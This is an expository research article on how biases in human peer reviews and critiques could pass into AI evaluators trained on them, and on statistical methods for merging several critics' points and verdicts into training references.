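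Results from Phan and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested three AI reviewers fine-tuned on peer reviews or similar data. These found 20%, 22% and 35% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for an average human review. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model given only a single prompt, found 69% in a subset of 60 papers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitating reviewers, because the systems use different underlying models and an evaluator that makes more points tends to have higher recall. TreeReview also relies on prompting but found only 25% of the flaws, so avoiding fine-tuning doesn't guarantee high recall. But DeepSeek's result shows that a model can find far more flaws than a typical reviewer mentions. A developer who trains such a model to reproduce single critiques risks teaching it to omit most of the flaws it can find.

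## Biases that more critics do not average out

Averaging many critics' scores cancels errors that differ from critic to critic, but not errors they share. Experiments have found that reviewers favour results they expected and papers by famous authors, and that people overrate long critiques. An AI evaluator trained on human critiques could learn these preferences along with the critics' skill, and more critiques of the same kind wouldn't correct them.

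Suppose that each critic's score differs from the true quality of a work by a shared bias plus an individual error, and that the individual errors are independent and average out to zero. Averaging k critics leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance of the individual errors by k:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / k

If the bias is 1 point and the variance is 4, the expected squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 for one critic and 1 + 1 = 2 for the average of four. A hundred critics would reduce it to 1.04, and no number of critics could bring it below 1.

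A bias that is the same for every work doesn't affect a ranking. If all reviewers score all papers one point too high, the best paper still comes first. The harmful biases depend on some feature of the work, such as the author's name, so they raise the scores of some papers more than others.

Because the noise ceiling counts shared errors as part of quality, an evaluator that reached it would reproduce every bias the reviewers share.

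### Results that reviewers expected

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a fictitious study to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology, a field that used rewards to change behaviour. Critics of the field claimed that rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. The fictitious study tested this claim with preschool children and puzzles.

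All the reviewers received the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney varied the results at random. For one group, the results favoured rewards. For another, he swapped the labels on two curves so that the same data counted against them. A third group saw no results. The reviewers' average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, were:

| | Results favour rewards | Results count against rewards | No results |
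|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Presentation of the data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated identical methods 1.8 points lower when they disliked the results. The first two groups returned only 26 reviews between them, so the size of the gap is uncertain (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.8 points). Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for and had no comparison group of reviewers with the opposite view.

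A surprising result is a poor reason to mark down the presentation of the data when only the labels had changed. It is arguably a reason to suspect a hidden mistake in the methods, which might justify some of the gap.

A larger randomised trial had a similar outcome. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), Emerson and colleagues gave each of 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals one of two versions of a report on a clinical trial. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version and also gave its methods higher scores. This general preference for positive findings may be separate from a preference for findings that confirm one's beliefs.

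### Famous authors

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how much an author's reputation matters, using a finance paper by two of the study's own authors. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

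Among the 313 reviewers in this comparison, 65% recommended rejection when they saw Inoua's name, 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw Smith's. Smith's name also raised the ratings on all six questions about the paper, including whether the data supported its conclusions.

More reviewers would make this bias more decisive. The table shows how often a majority of three or nine reviewers would recommend rejection if each decided independently at the measured rates:

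| Author shown | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 72% | 83% |
| None | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| Smith | 23% | 13% | 3% |

The choice of author's name changes the chance of rejection by about 43 percentage points with one reviewer and by 80 with nine. The effect grows because a larger panel more reliably reaches the verdict most reviewers lean towards, even if the name caused them to lean that way.

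The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so the effect on an ordinary paper is probably much smaller. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment across a whole conference on web search and data mining. Each paper had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Reviewers who could see the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top institutions. However, *The role of author identities in peer review* mentions published concerns about the WSDM experiment's design and methods. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little bias of this kind in reviews of abstracts.

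Many machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which should reduce bias, but this may not be enough for an AI evaluator. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could identify who wrote six out of ten recent papers, probably because its training data included earlier drafts and media coverage. The team had to alter the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers.

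### Long critiques, favourable critiques and citations

Developers sometimes train a critic model on people's ratings of critiques, and these ratings have their own biases. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) padded ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated the summary, copied in the reviewed paper's abstract and added filler, taking care not to add anything useful. They randomly assigned 458 researchers to rate either an original or a padded review.

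The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. The largest effect was on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, although the padding contained no new criticism. The experiment didn't test whether people also overrate long papers or long chatbot answers.

Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. They compared 418 pairs of ratings. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of one paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other researchers had rated them about equally good. On average, authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher. The comparison wasn't randomised, but the gap is large and the matching rules out the most obvious alternative explanations.

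Reviewers also seem to favour papers that cite them. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) studied two conferences, one in machine learning and one in economics and computation. It compared the scores that cited and uncited reviewers gave to the same paper, so differences in quality between papers couldn't affect the result. It also adjusted for expertise, seniority and how much each reviewer wanted to review the paper. At the economics conference, being cited raised a reviewer's score by about 0.23 on a five-point scale. At the machine learning conference, the estimate was 0.16 or 0.42 on a six-point scale, depending on the method.

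The study is observational, so cited reviewers might be more lenient for some reason the data didn't capture. Averaging also dilutes this bias, unlike the preference for famous authors, because only cited reviewers have it. If a paper cites one of its four reviewers, a rise of 0.23 in that reviewer's score raises the average by only 0.06.

### Which flaws critics write down

A set of critiques can be biased even if every criticism in it is true. Mahoney discovered this through a typing error. His manuscript described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, but its table of results had data for twelve. Only 25% of the reviewers who saw welcome results pointed out the contradiction, compared with 71% of those who saw unwelcome ones. Given the group sizes, that is 3 of 12 reviewers against 10 of 14, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant.

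Reviewers in the larger orthopaedics trial also detected more errors in the version that reported no difference. In the BMJ experiment with planted errors, reviewers who recommended rejection reported more of them.

One explanation is that reviewers decide whether they like a paper and then collect reasons. Another is that an unexpected result makes them read more closely, so they find more errors and then decide against the paper. Mahoney's experiment can't distinguish between these. Ratings of the methods correlated at 0.94 with the final recommendation, but this doesn't show which judgment reviewers made first.

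Both explanations cause the same problem for training. A developer who checked every criticism and deleted the false ones would keep the complaint about the eight children, because it is valid. The data would still teach an evaluator to be stricter about unwelcome results. A matching reward could make this worse, because an evaluator that reports the error gets no credit when the reference critique comes from a reviewer who liked the results and overlooked it.

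Critics also share a tendency to overlook flaws that are hard to find, such as those that take arithmetic to detect. In the data of Phan and colleagues, human reviewers found a slightly larger share of the critical flaws than of the minor ones, so critics may miss flaws more because they are laborious to find than because they are serious.

Payment can also influence which flaws people report. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had one group of annotators write critiques of AI answers and a separate group edit the answers to fix the problems. Some editors ignored the critiques and made the changes they thought necessary. The researchers inspected samples of these disagreements and found that the critique writers were right much more often.

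Their likely explanation is that an editor who acknowledges a major problem has to fix it, while a critique writer doesn't. The lengths of the edited answers fit this, since deleting text is easier than writing it. Edits that ignored the critiques shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while acceptable edits of the same answers lengthened them by 33. But the researchers didn't vary the incentive, so the evidence is only suggestive. Editors may also have been less skilled than critique writers, or may have honestly disagreed with them.

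A developer who saved money by having the same person criticise and repair each answer might get critiques that rarely mention problems requiring a rewrite. Hiring more annotators on the same terms wouldn't help, since they would all have the same incentive to avoid that work. HelpSteer3 separated the two jobs, so its critiques should be mostly free of this bias.

### Human reviews partly written by AI

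An estimated 17% to 21% of recent peer reviews involve AI assistance. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that AI may have substantially modified up to about 17% of the sentences in reviews at top computer science conferences. These figures aren't interchangeable, because the share of reviews with some AI text could be higher than the share of sentences.

Some of this assistance is official. In 2025, ICLR ran a randomised trial in which a language model commented on more than 20,000 draft reviews, and Howell and colleagues report that 27% of reviewers revised their reviews in response. Reviewers who make a vague criticism more specific after such a comment are still the source of the criticism, unlike reviewers who paste in a model's list of weaknesses.

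Two reviewers who use the same model can also make the same mistakes, so their errors no longer cancel. If a fifth of reviewers independently relied on the same model, 18% of four-person panels would include at least two of them:

1 − 0.8⁴ − (4 × 0.2 × 0.8³) = 0.18

The errors may also lean in one direction. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 125,000 reviews, which found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient and that the scores in fully AI-written reviews were too close together to separate good papers from bad. As more reviewers use AI, an evaluator trained on their reviews could learn this leniency as if it were human judgment.

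HelpSteer3 prohibited its annotators from using language models, and the companies that recruited them took measures to enforce the ban. Peer reviews written before capable chatbots existed also avoid the problem.

### What an evaluator would learn

None of these experiments trained an evaluator on biased critiques and then measured whether it had become biased in the same way. Most claims about inheritance are therefore inferences from how training works:

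| Bias in the human data | What an evaluator would probably learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers favour expected or positive results | To look harder for flaws when a result is surprising or negative | Inferred |
| Reviewers favour famous authors | To give higher scores when it sees or recognises a prestigious name | Shown in general models, but not traced to critiques |
| People overrate long critiques | To pad its critiques, if human ratings determine its reward | Inferred |
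| Authors overrate favourable reviews | To be lenient, if authors provide the ratings | Inferred |
| Reviewers favour papers that cite them | Very little, because it has no papers of its own to be cited | Inferred |
| Critics overlook laborious flaws | To skip checks such as recalculating a table | Inferred; the low recall of models trained on reviews fits this but has other possible causes |
| Annotators avoid problems they would have to fix | To suggest small changes to answers that need a rewrite | Inferred |
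| Reviewers use AI | To repeat the criticisms and leniency of other models | Inferred |

The inferences vary in strength. An evaluator can learn to favour long or famous work only if it can detect length or fame. It can easily measure length, but it can't identify a famous author if the developer removes the name and it doesn't recognise the paper. The citation bias is the least likely to transfer, since at most an evaluator might learn to favour papers that cite people who review often.

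Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave papers lower quality scores when they appeared to come from less prestigious universities. OpenAI trained this model on a vast range of text, any of which could have taught it to associate famous universities with good research. To show that critiques cause a bias, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on critiques that differ only in that bias and compare the copies.

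### How to detect a bias that critics share

Agreement statistics can't detect a shared bias, and the bias may even make them look better. In the earlier example of an intraclass correlation, the variance between papers was 1 and the variance between reviewers was 2, which gave a reliability of 1/3. Suppose that all reviewers also share a preference for some papers, unrelated to quality, and that this preference adds another 1 to the variance between papers:

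ICC = (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5

Reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.5, although the reviewers are no better at judging quality. Even the average of an unlimited number of reviewers would correlate with true quality at only √(1/2) = 0.71.

Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which reviewers of the same paper disagreed more when they couldn't see the authors' names. When names were visible, a famous one may have given reviewers a shared reason for a high score. The effect isn't well established. The meta-analysis of journal reviews found no detectable difference in agreement, but it had very little data on reviews with hidden names.

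Selecting critics for agreement can also preserve a bias. HelpSteer3 kept the three annotators who agreed most, because its researchers found in early data that outliers tended to be mistaken. But when most annotators share an error, the outlier may be the only one who is right. Armstrong and Hubbard asked editors of psychology journals about controversial papers they had published. Of the nine papers the editors described, only one had unanimous support from its reviewers, and four had split their reviewers evenly. Requiring consensus would have excluded most of these papers.

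A better way to detect bias is to change one irrelevant feature of a work and see whether the judgments change. Howell and colleagues did this with ten papers from a leading scientific journal. They kept the text of each paper the same but varied the author's name and university, pairing Harvard and Stanford with less prestigious public universities in the same states. Showing an author's identity lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. The university's prestige had a smaller and mostly not robust effect on these recommendations, but it affected quality scores in every field.

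This test is easy to run on a model, which can judge the same paper thousands of times with no memory of the earlier versions. A developer can also look at the probability the model assigns to each possible score. A model might give two versions the same score but assign more probability to a higher score for the version from a famous university. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that bias towards prestigious institutions was stronger in these probabilities than in the scores.

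People remember what they have read, so each critic should see only one version, chosen at random. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a bias then requires about 16 × variance / bias² critics per version. For the bias of 1 and variance of 4 in the opening example, that is 64 critics per version, or 128 in total. A bias half as large would require four times as many.

When an experiment is impractical, developers can compare critics who have different interests in the same work, as Stelmakh and colleagues did with reviewers whose own research was or was not cited in the paper under review. If annotators who must fix an answer report fewer major problems than annotators who only criticise it, at least one group is probably biased, even if the members of each group agree among themselves.

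Researchers also have to decide which features should be irrelevant. An author's name doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but a surprising result may be a legitimate reason for extra scrutiny. Mahoney's typing error avoids this problem because both versions contained the same contradiction. A developer could deliberately plant the same error in two versions of a paper with opposite results, then compare how often critics report it. Planted errors can also reveal flaws that every critic misses, whereas changing a name or a result can't reveal a flaw that critics miss in both versions.

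## Combining the points of several critiques

A developer with several critiques of the same work usually needs to combine them into one list of points before training or testing an AI evaluator on them. It is safest to keep every point that holds up when checked against the work, even if only one critic raised it. Keeping only the points that critics share discards most of the flaws they found, often including the most serious ones.

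### From four critiques to one list

Suppose that a user asks an AI to plan a Monday in a city for under €60, in at most 150 words. The answer suggests an art museum (€18), lunch (€15), a castle (€12) and dinner (€22), and gives the total as €57. Four critics respond (the example is invented):

- Critic A: "The art museum closes on Mondays. Friendly tone, but too long."
- Critic B: "This runs to 210 words. Lunch has no vegetarian option."
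- Critic C: "The stops are in a sensible order, but the prices come to €67, which is over budget."
- Critic D: "Far too wordy. The route crosses the river three times for no reason, and the castle doesn't admit visitors."

Setting the praise aside leaves eight criticisms. Three of them concern length, so merging duplicates leaves six. The developer then checks each one and ranks the valid ones by severity:

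| Point | Critics | Check | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum closes on Mondays | A | True, according to its website | Serious |
| The plan costs €67 | C | True: 18 + 15 + 12 + 22 = 67 | Serious |
| The answer exceeds 150 words | A, B, D | True: it has 210 | Moderate |
| The route crosses the river three times | D (C liked the order) | True, according to a map | Minor |
| Lunch has no vegetarian option | B | True, but the user didn't ask for one | Trivial |
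| The castle doesn't admit visitors | D | False: it sells tickets | Removed |

A rule that keeps a point only if at least two critics made it would keep only the complaint about length and drop both flaws that could cause the user serious trouble. Three critics mentioned the length because it is easy to notice, so the number of critics who make a point is a poor guide to its severity.

Merging can delete points by mistake. Critic D's "far too wordy" might be a separate criticism, about the style and not the limit. Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *GOODPOINT*, merged reviewers' points automatically while preparing training data. A language model turned each point into a list of numbers, and if two lists had a similarity above 0.5, the team kept one point at random. Three researchers also compared some pairs by hand. Only 5% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.45 to 0.55 made the same point,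 and even above 0.65, a quarter made different points. These are samples of 20 pairs each, but if both steps used the same similarity measure, the 0.5 threshold probably deleted many distinct criticisms.

In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) merged points on a much larger scale, using reviews of 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They sorted the points into 23 categories, had a language model group those on the same topic, and kept the longest correct version from each group. PhD students checked the grouping for 50 papers and found 93% of it correct. Merging reduced the number of points by only 14%, from 134,800 to 115,900, as one would expect if reviewers rarely repeat each other.

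Combining contradictory critiques requires deciding who is right, but some procedures avoid that decision. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to merge annotators' comments for *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, they told it to ignore conflicting statements and not to judge the answers itself. In one case, a user insisted that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised him, and one AI answer began by correcting the name to Geoffrey Howe. An annotator complained that this answer hadn't pointed out the wrong name, while another comment praised it for naming the right person. GPT-5 left both comments out of its list, although the answer's first line shows that the complaint was wrong.

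GPT-5 also discarded a remark that Hurd's real first name was Douglas, judging it extraneous. Douglas Hurd was one of Thatcher's ministers, but neither answer mentioned him. The remark therefore pointed to a flaw in both answers, but the annotator hadn't phrased it as a criticism.

Deng and colleagues did try to settle contradictions by having a language model decide which reviewer was right, based on the area chair's summary of the discussion. The students agreed with 81% of these decisions. But area chairs don't address every dispute. When another model graded the summaries on how well they covered the main disputed points, the average score was below 3 out of 5.

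### Which points to keep

The simplest rules can be compared with the earlier model, in which each critic independently has a chance p of finding each flaw. With four critics, the share of all flaws that ends up on the list is:

keep every point: 1 − (1 − p)⁴

keep points that at least two critics raised: 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

The last row of this table assumes a checker who accepts 95% of the valid points:

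| Rule | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one critic's list | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Keep every point (the union) | 34% | 76% | 94% |
| Require two of four critics | 5% | 35% | 69% |
| Require a majority (three of four) | 0.4% | 8% | 31% |
| Keep every point that passes a check (the verified union) | 33% | 72% | 89% |

If a developer pays four critics who each find 30% of the flaws, and keeps only the flaws that at least two of them report, the resulting list is barely more complete than one critic's. If each critic finds 10%, the list is only half as complete as one critic's.

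Requiring agreement also keeps mostly the obvious flaws. In the earlier example with 10 easy flaws and 30 hard ones, requiring at least two of four critics to name a flaw keeps 73% of the easy flaws that anyone found but only 8% of the hard ones. An evaluator trained on such a list would get little practice at finding the flaws people usually miss.

Deng and colleagues found that one reviewer's points covered 5.1 of the study's 23 categories on average, while all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. The categories are broad, and some may not apply to a given paper, so the figures understate how many individual flaws pooling adds.

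Keeping only the points that more than one critic raised filters out some false points, but peer reviews seem to contain few of them. If a share v of the points that only one critic raised is valid, this rule discards v / (1 − v) valid points for every invalid one. Phan and colleagues found that 94.2% of these points were valid, only slightly below the rate for shared points. At that rate, the rule discards about 16 valid points for each invalid one. Their model was lenient in judging validity, but even if only 75% were valid, the rule would discard three valid points for each invalid one.

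By this arithmetic, keeping only the points that critics share works better when most unshared points are false, assuming a false point does as much harm as a missing real one. This could happen with careless critics. Suppose a work has 10 flaws, and each of four critics finds three of them and adds six false criticisms. Keeping every point gives about 7.6 real flaws and up to 24 false ones. Keeping only points made by at least two critics gives about 3.5 real flaws and hardly any false ones, as long as the critics make different mistakes. The shorter list is therefore the better reference unless a competent checker is available, which would do better still.

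Agreement is also useful for points that nobody can check, such as the complaint that a story's ending falls flat. If three of four readers make that complaint, other readers will probably react the same way. But Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) warn in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* that reducing many opinions to one may be inappropriate when many different answers are equally valid. For matters of taste, a developer can keep each point and record how many critics made it, which preserves minority opinions without presenting them as everyone's.

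### Ways to check a point

The most general check is to have a person or model compare the criticism with the work itself. Phan and colleagues describe an AI reviewer that complained that a paper didn't adequately explain how much computation its method required. The paper reported training times of 4,292 seconds for its method and 5,443 for a standard one, so anyone who checked the manuscript could reject the criticism.

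Other criticisms depend on facts outside the work. Phan and colleagues searched a database of earlier papers to check reviewers' claims about originality. The search found only 34% of the works the reviewers had cited, and researchers judged the evidence sufficient to assess just 17% of the claims. A checker that rejected every point it couldn't confirm would therefore discard most complaints that an idea isn't new. It would do better to label such points "unconfirmed" than "false".

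A developer can test some points more decisively by counting the words in an answer, adding up its prices, or running a program on the input that supposedly breaks it. A crash confirms the criticism, but if the program doesn't crash, the critic may still have found a real bug and described the wrong input. Few tests can confirm that code is hard to read or that an explanation is confusing.

Authors' responses are a third source of evidence. Authors know their work well and have good reason to look for mistakes in criticism of it, but they also have a stake in the outcome. Deng and colleagues looked for points that authors had explicitly disputed, and again had a model use the area chair's summary to decide who was right. This marked at least one point as wrong in 37% of reviews, compared with 8% when they looked for contradictions between reviewers.

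Many of those decisions are doubtful. The students who checked them agreed with 80% of the decisions on accepted papers but only 50% of those on rejected papers. When an area chair's summary is negative overall and doesn't discuss the disputed point, readers can't tell whether the chair rejected the authors' defence or never considered it. Deng and colleagues found that their annotators tended to side with the reviewer in these cases.

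### Learning from authors' responses

Mun and colleagues used authors' responses to reviews as the main training signal for GoodPoint, a model that gives researchers feedback on their papers. Their data covers about 19,000 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2026. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into points and paired each with the authors' reply. A point counted as successful if the authors agreed with it and either promised a revision or deferred it to future work.

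The training had two stages, starting from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

1. The model learned to imitate the successful points in reviews of 6,000 papers.
2. It then learned from pairs of critiques to prefer the better one. In some pairs, one critique contained more points that authors had accepted. In others, a language model had spoiled a good critique by making it generic, vague, inaccurate, trivial or rude.

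The team tested the results in three ways. After a filter removed low-quality points, a separate model predicted whether authors would accept each remaining one. The team also compared the points with those that several human reviewers had raised and the authors had accepted. Finally, 13 researchers judged feedback on their own papers.

| Model | Predicted success | Precision against shared human points | Recall of shared human points | Authors agreed | Authors would act |
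|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 8% | 7% | 8% | 42% | 32% |
| GoodPoint after stage 1 | 9% | 14% | 11% | – | – |
| GoodPoint after stage 2 | 15% | 9% | 11% | 58% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 13% | 17% | 72% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 13% | 17% | – | – |

Training clearly changed the model, and after the first stage its precision was slightly higher than that of much larger models. But that test has the same weakness as the agreement rule, because a valid criticism that only one reviewer made gets no credit.

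The predictions of success are also weak evidence. In a test on 1,000 human points, of which authors had accepted 864, the predictor was right 72% of the time. Always answering "accepted" would have been right 86% of the time. Because the team had trained the predictor on equal numbers of accepted and disputed points, it is more useful for spotting bad points than this comparison suggests, but it still makes many errors.

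The labels have a similar problem. Two members of the team labelled whether the authors had accepted the criticism in each of 111 points, and they agreed on 87% of the points. Cohen's kappa was nevertheless zero, because nearly every label was "accepted". The sample therefore provides little evidence that the labels correctly identify the disputed points.

The most direct evidence is the judgments of the 13 authors, who rated the trained model's feedback as significantly more specific and helpful than the original model's. Agreement rose from 42% to 58%, but with only about 65 points per model, the increase falls just short of statistical significance.

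Even accurate labels would carry the authors' bias. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, community norms and the incentives of the rebuttal shape what authors write. Agreeing to add a citation takes little effort and pleases the reviewer. Agreeing that the main idea isn't new could get the paper rejected, and no revision would fix the problem. A reviewer who makes that objection may therefore be right without the point counting as "successful".

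GoodPoint's output fits this concern. After the second stage, the share of its feedback consisting of successful points about missing citations rose about eightfold from the original model's, while the share consisting of successful points about novelty fell to zero. These figures rely on the same imperfect predictor, and novelty may already have been a rare topic. Still, training a model to make criticisms that authors accept rewards it for avoiding the ones they find hardest to accept.

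A developer could reduce this bias by keeping the points an author concedes and sending the disputed ones to an independent checker instead of deleting them. Conceding a damaging point goes against the author's own interest, so it is good evidence that the point is valid. An author's objection is much weaker evidence that a point is false.

### What existing datasets discard

Some datasets combine critiques by having people edit a common draft. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of critiquing ability, used GPT-4 to draft its reference critiques. Several annotators corrected each draft, and a supervisor summarised their versions. The researchers then inspected 5% of the results and sent work back if it contained too many errors. For mathematics and code, they gave GPT-4 the correct answers when it drafted the critiques, and for factual questions they urged annotators to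 search the internet.

They chose this method because annotators who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes overlooked obvious or severe problems. It was also cheaper. An earlier project had paid $8 per critique, and at that rate writing all 3,608 would have cost nearly $29,000.

The supervisor's summary discards the record of who disagreed about what. The shared draft also makes the annotators less independent, because they are all more likely to miss a flaw that GPT-4 missed. The average revision rate was 25% for critiques of single answers and 35% for comparisons of two answers, which suggests that GPT-4 wrote much of the final text. The annotators may have left its text alone because it was good, or because accepting a plausible draft is easier than looking for what it lacks.

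For their creative-writing test, Wang and colleagues had three annotators independently compare each pair of texts, such as stories or film reviews, and explain their assessments. Gemini 3 Flash then merged similar points, removed vague ones and resolved conflicts. The researchers also removed every comparison on which the annotators disagreed, which reduced the set from 350 to 207.

That step discarded 41% of the comparisons, along with any valid criticisms they contained. It made the references cleaner but removed the cases in which two good readers want different things from a story. A high score on the remaining 207 comparisons shows that an evaluator can recognise what readers agree on, but not how it would handle a story that divides them.

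Both datasets could have kept this information. A developer can store the original critiques alongside the merged list and record who raised each point and why any point was removed. Other researchers could then merge the critiques by a different rule without paying for new ones.

### Weighting critics by their accuracy

Statisticians can give more weight to reliable annotators without having an answer key. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they agree with the others. It works well for fixed categories but, as Braylan and colleagues explain, it fails on free text because two people almost never write the same thing.

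One solution is to measure the distance between annotations instead of requiring exact matches. Annotators count as more reliable if their work tends to be close to the others'. *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations* (2024) describes a related method called RASA, which represents each written answer as numbers and uses them to estimate the true answer, giving more weight to reliable workers.

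This makes sense for translations, where good answers resemble each other. It works poorly for critiques, because two correct critics can make entirely different points. In the day-trip example, the methods would probably favour one of the three critics who complained about length. Critic C, the only one who added up the prices, would look like an outlier.

Splitting the texts into claims first helps. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, developed a method for search engines that summarise several web pages. A language model judges whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The claims used to score a page come only from other pages, so its author can't choose easy ones. The score for two pages is:

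how often they agree about the same claim − how often they agree when each is judged on a different claim

The subtraction removes agreement that would occur anyway. Suppose that half the claims are true, and that two pages each support 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Their verdicts match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 when they judge the same claim and 0.5 when they judge different claims, so their score is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. A page that supports every claim scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The system drops pages with low scores and writes the summary from the rest.

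Applied to critiques, this would penalise careless critics and those who agree with everything. But a specialist who comments on few of the other critics' points would also score low, and the system would drop their entire critique. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it would reward critics for sharing a bias.

The method in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) is a closer fit for critiques because it estimates separately how often a source omits true facts and how often it states false ones. The paper illustrates the problem with three websites that list the cast of a Harry Potter film. Only one includes Rupert Grint, who was in it, and only one includes Johnny Depp, who wasn't. Majority voting rejects both names, while accepting every name that appears on at least one site keeps both. The solution is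 to learn that the site listing Depp often makes false claims, and that a site listing only Daniel Radcliffe leaves people out but makes no false claims.

The same reasoning can be applied to a criticism that only one of four critics made. Suppose that it starts with even odds of being valid, and that each critic raises 30% of valid points and 2% of invalid ones. The critic who made it multiplies the odds by 0.30 / 0.02 = 15. Each of the three who didn't multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.98 = 0.71:

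odds = 15 × 0.71³ ≈ 5.5, or a probability of about 85%

If the other three usually found 90% of valid points, each would multiply the odds by 0.10 / 0.98 instead, and the probability would fall to about 2%. So when other critics don't mention a flaw, that is strong evidence against it only if they are thorough, which peer reviewers are not.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on book authors and film directors, and Jiang and colleagues tested theirs on web searches, so it isn't known how well either works on critiques. Both methods need an accurate way to tell when different critics are making the same point. Estimating two error rates per critic also takes many critiques from each one. ICLR's 2026 reviewers wrote about four reviews each, which is probably too few, while HelpSteer3's annotators wrote roughly 35 critiques each.

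## Combining verdicts and severity ratings

A merged list can keep every valid point, but a developer who needs a single verdict has to reconcile conflicting ones. With only three or four critics per item, a plain average of independent verdicts is hard to improve on. Discussion makes critics on the same panel agree more, but there is little evidence that it makes separate panels agree more with each other. When critics disagree about values, it is better to keep the whole spread of verdicts.

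Critics can weigh the same flaws differently, as the readers of the stem cell study did, so merging their points doesn't settle the verdict. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it and it had no "fatal flaw". Beygelzimer and colleagues report two papers on which the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The conference accepted both on conditions the committees set together.

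Severity ratings are harder to combine than verdicts because critics rate only the flaws they raised. In the day-trip example, the three critics who didn't mention the museum's closing day might all call it serious once they knew about it. A developer can send the merged list back to every critic, ask for a severity rating on each point, and combine those ratings in the same ways as verdicts.

### Learning one mapping from criteria to verdicts

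Many review forms have separate scores for criteria such as novelty and experiments, as well as an overall score. Reviewers weigh the criteria differently, so a novel paper with weak experiments may be rejected only because its reviewers happened to care most about experiments.

The organisers of the 2013 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried to set in advance how reviewers should weigh the criteria. They told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and did not score 1 on any. A clearly written but boring paper could meet this standard, and many reviewers ignored the instructions.

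Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, proposed learning the weights from the reviews themselves. They look for a single function that turns criterion scores into an overall score and stays as close as possible to the overall scores reviewers gave. The function must be monotonic, meaning that a review with equal or higher scores on every criterion can't get a lower overall score. In this invented example, nine reviewers each judge a different paper:

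| Novelty | Experiments | Overall scores from reviewers | Score from the shared mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 8, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 6, 5, 5 | 5 |

In the first row, the median score of 7 gives the lowest possible total absolute difference, 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 5. The reviewer who gave a 3 cared much more about experiments than the others did, and the mapping replaces that 3 with a 7. It also raises the 6 in the second row to 7, because a paper with equal novelty and better experiments can't score lower than those in the first row. When a paper has several reviews, the final step takes the median of their new scores.

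Noothigattu and colleagues chose absolute differences because, within the family of measures they considered, no other choice meets three conditions:

- If all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the method returns that score.
- If one paper's scores, sorted from high to low, are all at least as high as another's, it doesn't end up with a lower result.
- No reviewer can pull the results closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

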